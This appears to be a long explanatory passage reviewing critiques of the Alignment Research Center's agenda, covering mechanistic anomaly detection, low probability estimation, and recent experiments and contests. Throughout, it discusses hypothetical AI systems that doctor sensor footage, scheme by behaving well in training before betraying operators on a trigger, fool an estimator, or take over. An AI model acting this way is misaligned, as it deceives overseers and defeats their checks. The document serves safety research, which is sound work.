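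On the AXRP podcast in 2023, Xu told host Daniel Filan that a new situation need not involve a new mechanism. For example, an AI that has learned to add can use the same method to add larger numbers than it has ever seen. Xu also argued that false alarms are manageable as long as the world doesn't change. If something never happened in a million clean cases, it can't happen much more often than once in a million, so a program can flag everything new and still raise few alarms.

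That is true of any single cause, but many rare causes can add up to a common event. In an extreme example from the 2022 post, a billion equally important mechanisms each account for a billionth of the behaviour. With ε at one in a billion, the program would treat all of them as suspect. Matolcsi's drills could work the same way, since each new model of drill may be rare while robbers with some unfamiliar tool are common. Filan proposed a case in which the devil turns up and the AI has to beat him at chess to keep the diamond, and Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism.

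### Half-finished tampering

ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering having to fake every sensor's reading at once. In Matolcsi's version, an AI proposes a set of actions in a code that people can't read, and a powerful predictor works out what the cameras would show. If you delete half the actions from an honest plan, the AI may fail to lock the door and the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will all show that it's gone. If you do the same to a plan that doctors the cameras, one may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. So if any subset of the actions leads to inconsistent footage, the plan involves tampering.

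Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but doesn't see what it has to do with heuristic explanations, because anyone could delete actions at random, or add noise to the AI's internal activity, without explaining anything. He supports such experiments, which people sometimes call "getting the AI drunk". But he suspected that ARC had added the idea after realising that MAD failed in new situations, and he asked anyone who knew the history to correct him.

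He is partly wrong about the history, because the appendix to the 2022 post already contains a related idea that deletes parts of an explanation instead of actions. Xu explained it to Filan using two sensors, a camera and a scale. In training the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor registers it half the time. Unrelated sensors would both register it a quarter of the time, but these do so half the time because the diamond causes both readings. An explanation that covers 99.9% of this pattern has to include that common cause but can leave out the rare coincidence of both sensors failing together.

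In a new case, the program tries to drop parts of the explanation so that what remains still accounts for each sensor reading separately but not for the two together. It can do this if somebody has tampered with both sensors, but not if a real diamond causes both readings. The nanobot defence should pass, because it protects the diamond in a new way but the diamond still causes the readings as usual. As Xu puts it, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be there for any reason. This version does depend on explanations, but Christiano had mostly set it aside in 2022 until ARC knew more about what those explanations would look like.

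Matolcsi's other objections are to the version that deletes actions. Trying every subset of actions takes exponential time, since even a hundred actions have about 10³⁰ subsets. He isn't very worried about this, because he expects some efficient search to work well enough.

Tampering through other people is harder to catch. If the AI hires a team to doctor the cameras, half of its plan leads either to no tampering or to complete tampering, and the footage is consistent either way. ARC's answer was to delete parts of the explanation, such as the step in which the team reaches the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work for an honest plan, whose success also depends on facts like gravity being constant. He doesn't know whether the predicted footage would stay consistent if that fact were deleted. Xu's rule seems to answer this, because gravity is needed to explain the training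 data and so can't be deleted.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano also warned against abandoning methods too early because of cases with outside agents. The agent must still do something to tamper with the sensors, so a method that works without agents may well extend to cases with them.

The last objection is that the robber may attack the cameras too. If you delete half of the honest guard's actions, the robber takes over the cameras the guard no longer defends. The footage becomes inconsistent, and the program flags the guard. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. Xu's rule might also help here, since the program would have to keep whatever explains each camera's reading, including the guard's defence of that camera. Nobody can test that until ARC can produce the explanations.

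The approach also assumes that a program can always tell two different causes apart in reasonable time. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that a precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. His hardest case is Fermat's test for prime numbers, which picks a random number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, and someone who knew only this test couldn't tell them from primes. This isn't a counterexample, because better tests exist, but mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. Christiano thought that if different causes can be impossible to tell apart, every other approach to alignment would face the same problem.

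### When betrayal is nothing unusual

Matolcsi doubts that MAD would catch a schemer even without tampering. The schemer behaves well in training and betrays its operators later for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. A definition of "the usual reason" that is broad enough to allow for new situations may therefore cover the betrayal too, while a narrow one may cause constant false alarms. The schemer may also have done small subversive things during training that nobody noticed, in which case the trusted data already contain examples of betrayal.

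In 2023, Filan had put a similar case to Xu, an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour would have to include the fact that all of training took place before day 50. That stops being true on day 50, so a program can flag the change without knowing what the AI will do next. Xu admitted that the same rule might flag an AI trained entirely before 2024 when it first sees a date in 2024.

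This is a good answer to the claim that the betrayal has the same cause, because a full account of a schemer's good behaviour has to include the fact that no opportunity for betrayal had come up. It doesn't help with false positives, since many harmless facts also stay the same throughout training. The 2022 post suggests that for deceptive alignment it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people look at it, which is practical only if there aren't too many such situations. Hilton agreed in his reply to Matolcsi that false positives were among the objections that concerned him most.

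### Quirky models, and MAD since 2025

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives some experimental evidence on how often simple detectors get this wrong. The researchers trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of sixteen names like Alice, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of sixteen names like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice names and twelve Bob names. The hard Alice questions are a mild version of the nanobot problem, because they are new but harmless.

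Each detector's score was the probability that it rated a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard method, which measures how far the model's internal activity is from its normal average, scored 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases did better, with top scores of 0.94 and 0.79. But in the most important real use, a detector has to catch the first betrayal without such data.

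The averages combine tasks with very different results. On arithmetic, detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five tasks they averaged between 0.42 and 0.53 for Llama, no better than guessing. Three of these failures mean little, because Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule. On a fourth task, about city populations, the correct answer was "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, a much bigger change than the researchers intended. On the fifth, judging the sentiment of a text, the average was about 0.5 for both models, and even the best detector reached only about 0.75.

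An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing from the prompt. With more names, detection became harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. Detectors also scored about as high when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. MAD is supposed to achieve this, since the cause is unusual even when the answer is right, but the detectors may also have still been relying on the names.

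These detectors look for statistical outliers and don't explain anything, so their failures don't show that ARC's version would fail. The failures do support Matolcsi's expectation that unfamiliar but harmless cases are hard to separate from bad ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

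*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes ARC's shift that year to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at predicting what networks do. In ARC's June 2026 update, Winer lists MAD as an optional ingredient of the plan. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well in ways the operator didn't intend) if it worked. But he writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

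In a footnote to his own post two months later, Christiano says he still believes that explanations will help ARC to train models on the causes of what people observe. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck, and refers readers to an old post for the basic intuition. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that no particular objection worried him as much as the fact that nobody knew what the algorithms would look like. Winer's account suggests that this was still true for MAD in 2026.

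## Estimating the chance of rare catastrophes: the third post and the results since

The other use ARC planned for its explanations is low probability estimation (LPE), the subject of Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose you have a catastrophe detector and enough compute to run an AI and the detector on 10,000 inputs. If the AI does something catastrophic on 1 input in 100, you will see about 100 catastrophes and can estimate the rate well. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, you will see none about 90% of the time, and if it is 1 in a trillion, you will almost certainly see none. If you see no catastrophes, you can't tell which of these two lower rates the AI has. But over a billion uses, an AI with the 1 in 100,000 rate would cause about 10,000 catastrophes, while one with the 1 in a trillion rate would probably cause none.

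ARC wanted a general method for estimating such rates when sampling fails. Such a method could expose a scheming AI that behaved perfectly throughout a short test. It could also help with less sinister failures, such as a chatbot occasionally getting "angry" and unpredictable, a problem that matters more if the AI runs critical infrastructure or a military unit.

### Untrue, unnecessary and unkind

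One of ARC's main ideas was to break a rare event into several less rare ones and multiply their probabilities. This works best when an AI misbehaves only if three conditions hold at once, each condition holds for 1 input in 1,000, and the conditions are independent because whoever defined the inputs chose each one separately. A sample of 10,000 inputs then contains about ten examples of each condition and almost certainly none of all three together, but multiplying the three probabilities still gives the right answer, 1 in a billion.

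Matolcsi imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But real prompts may not fit this assumption, because people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the chance would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

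That correlation is a fact about the people writing the prompts, so the model's weights may not reveal it. This is again the problem of empirical regularities. ARC answered that it only needs to know about the correlation if the model has learned it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it rules out most everyday uses, because a model usually hasn't learned how often something will trigger it.

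### Training the number down

The estimate could still be useful in training. An attacker, probably another AI, would look for distributions of inputs on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is fairly high, and the developer would train the model until the estimate fell. Ordinary adversarial training needs a specific input that makes the model misbehave, while this version would need only a distribution of inputs on which misbehaviour is likely enough to raise the estimate noticeably. Matolcsi thinks the idea is promising and that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful.

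He is more worried about ARC's ambitious version. It seems very hard to him to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic, and harder still to predict that a model might misbehave on it when you can't point to a single example. The estimate also has to be very reliable, or training will teach the model to fool the estimator without removing the danger. And a scheming model could wait for a trigger so improbable under any distribution people construct that the training signal would vanish. ARC acknowledged this problem but had not solved it.

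Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive after release. This avoids guessing which inputs are dangerous, but it makes the probabilities to be estimated smaller. It also requires a definition of catastrophe so strict that a harmless model would never satisfy it by accident.

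### Ten random words

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that LPE may not work at all. His example is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from an English dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there.

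The question may be slightly less hopeless than he suggests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so for each story it begins, you can calculate the chance of that ending without waiting for it to appear. But this doesn't help much if most of the probability comes from a few strange stories that never turn up in the sample, which is the difficulty he describes.

Here too, ARC usually responded that it only needs to know such probabilities "as well as the model does", a standard Matolcsi never understood. His colleagues sometimes talked instead about what gradient descent "knows", meaning probabilities that training has somehow built into the weights. He starts to explain this in the post, then stops and admits that he was "just regurgitating half-remembered words".

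He does understand another reading, in which a schemer has its own estimate of the probability that its signal to strike will appear, and ARC extracts that estimate. But this is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and extracting a probability from a model is no different from extracting its belief about the colour of a ball. The estimate is in the model's reasoning when it makes its plan, so he doesn't see how studying a distribution of inputs would help find it.

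### One token in a billion

ARC had tested LPE on a much easier question. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled Spanish. They estimated how often a given token, a word or piece of a word, would be the model's top prediction. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens with true frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

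Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the new distribution, it gets a weight of 1/1,000. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), used ARC's presumption of independence. It records the model's internal activity on many random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one of which points towards the target token. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records would give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

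QLD did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both versions of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling only works if you can find inputs that cause the event. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function, no feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random would immediately give the right probability. Their other reason was that training against an importance-sampling estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training, while QLD might offer something new.

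Matolcsi, whom Wu and Hilton thank for theoretical contributions, likes the paper but says that "it ultimately presents a negative result for our methods". He also calls QLD a very simple method only vaguely based on the presumption of independence, so the negative result is weak evidence about what a better method could do.

Later work makes the result look less negative. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often misses every triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives such an estimate an infinite penalty, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

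Parulekar and Liu used a scoring rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and added a method of their own. It starts with a population of simulated internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If half survive each of 20 rounds, the estimate is about 1 in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates mainly to QLD's assumption that uncorrelated parts are independent.

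All of this concerns single tokens. Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to Matolcsi's question. Their method alters a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, then corrects for the change. It needs far fewer samples than sampling the unaltered model until such answers appear. But it starts from a fixed prompt and is still a form of importance sampling.

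### Matching sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly worked on the simpler question of how to estimate a network's average behaviour. Its matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same compute. For a trained network, the estimator may also need advice about the structure that training added.

In ARC's June 2026 update, Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". In practice, it means following the rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones, and applying it to a network's parts as well as to the whole network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. QLD seems to break this rule, because it learns from samples what the model's internal activity looks like.

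Winer's example comes from number theory. The Liouville function λ(*n*) is +1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion.

Suppose you check 1,000 of them and find 530 with +1 and 470 with −1. The sampling estimate is 60/1,000, or 0.06, because it assumes that the other numbers have the same split. A mechanistic estimator presumes that λ is +1 half the time and that its values are unrelated. Under that presumption, you can't infer anything about the rest from the numbers you checked, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, which is practically zero. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is probably around 0.00003, while a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is therefore about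 a thousand times closer if its assumptions hold.

Mathematicians proved long ago that λ averages out to zero. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is equivalent to saying that the sum of the first *N* values grows more slowly than *N* to any power above ½, which is roughly how coin flips behave. It implies that the average is very close to zero for large *N*, as Winer estimates. It doesn't imply that the values are independent, although Winer writes that it would.

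The values of λ are not literally independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2*n*) is always −λ(*n*). The hypothesis also doesn't settle whether neighbouring values, such as λ(*n*) and λ(*n* + 1), are unrelated in the long run. The doubling rule is a simple example of the structure that ARC expects to find wherever a presumption fails. Taking such structure into account can improve the estimate.

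### Random networks

ARC has made the most progress on random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These are simple networks with random weights, in which each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the known weights of one such network to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running it on any of them.

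This is easy for a single neuron. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing negative values with zero gives an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Deeper in the network, the values don't follow exact bell curves, so the method tracks their cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The method updates the cumulants layer by layer. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate in wide networks but takes more compute.

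Wu and colleagues studied a related class of networks with a fixed number of layers. They proved that when the target error is small enough, their method needs less compute than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the most elaborate versions started to do worse than sampling.

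They also tested rare events by estimating how often a number computed by a 4-layer network would exceed a high threshold. Using the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, their method was off by less than 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, where sampling does worse than guessing zero. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability got close to 1 in 57 million. This is a real success for LPE that ARC did not have when Matolcsi wrote. But the event is a simple threshold in a random network, so the result provides little evidence about questions like his ten random words.

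The gains don't yet carry over to training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

### A contest with $150,000 in prizes

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to do better on random MLPs. The contest allowed any method, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

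The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. Many used evenly spread inputs and skipped neurons that seldom fired. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries, reports that the best mechanistic method had about eight times the squared error of a sampler with evenly spread inputs. ARC's expectation was therefore wrong for the methods people could find in a few months. This doesn't refute the MSP, which is only the claim that a good enough mechanistic method exists, judged against plain random sampling.

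For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to help methods like ARC's compete. In *Everything we tried*, the participant 504aldo reported being in about tenth place with such a method and measuring a 200-fold advantage over sampling. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed compute, so 504aldo, working with Claude, found less compute-intensive ways to track the third-order cumulants and a shortcut for most of the fourth-order ones. These are 504aldo's own measurements from before the final evaluation. The results of the two phases fit Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that mechanistic methods do better as networks get wider and worse as they get deeper.

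### From 10 parameters to 432

Progress on trained networks, which include schemers, has been much slower. In 2025, Matolcsi's exchange with Hilton produced a concrete test, which was to find one method that explains several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. The closest published work is the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of task. *AlgZoo* credits Matolcsi among the people who did the work. ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

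| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | almost 100% | much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

The smallest network takes two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and only has to pick the smaller one. Its choice depends on whether *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ is positive, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions of the plane the inputs fall in. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in a sliver next to the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. The angle of that sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately. By surprise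 accounting, the explanation comes to about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did.

The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. ARC also worked out roughly what five of the 432-parameter network's sixteen neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the others have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and ARC couldn't use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough". In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described matching sampling on such tiny models as surprisingly difficult.

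This falls well short of Matolcsi's test. People analyzed the networks by hand, one at a time, and all three networks do the same task. ARC calls the work a warm-up for a more automatic approach. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so the networks have no facts about the outside world to learn, and ARC can't blame the failure on missing knowledge of the data. The work also estimates average accuracy rather than the chance of a rare event. For rare events in trained language models, all the competing methods described above still rely on samples.

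### Christiano's odds

Since his return in 2026, Christiano has given ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals he has in mind are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend them to real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling can't. His figure is at the bottom of the 10–20% range that Matolcsi reported from ARC in 2025, though the two aren't strictly comparable because Christiano's has a deadline.

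Matolcsi thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the likelihood of failure and for smaller benefits along the way, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to lower that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He says that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
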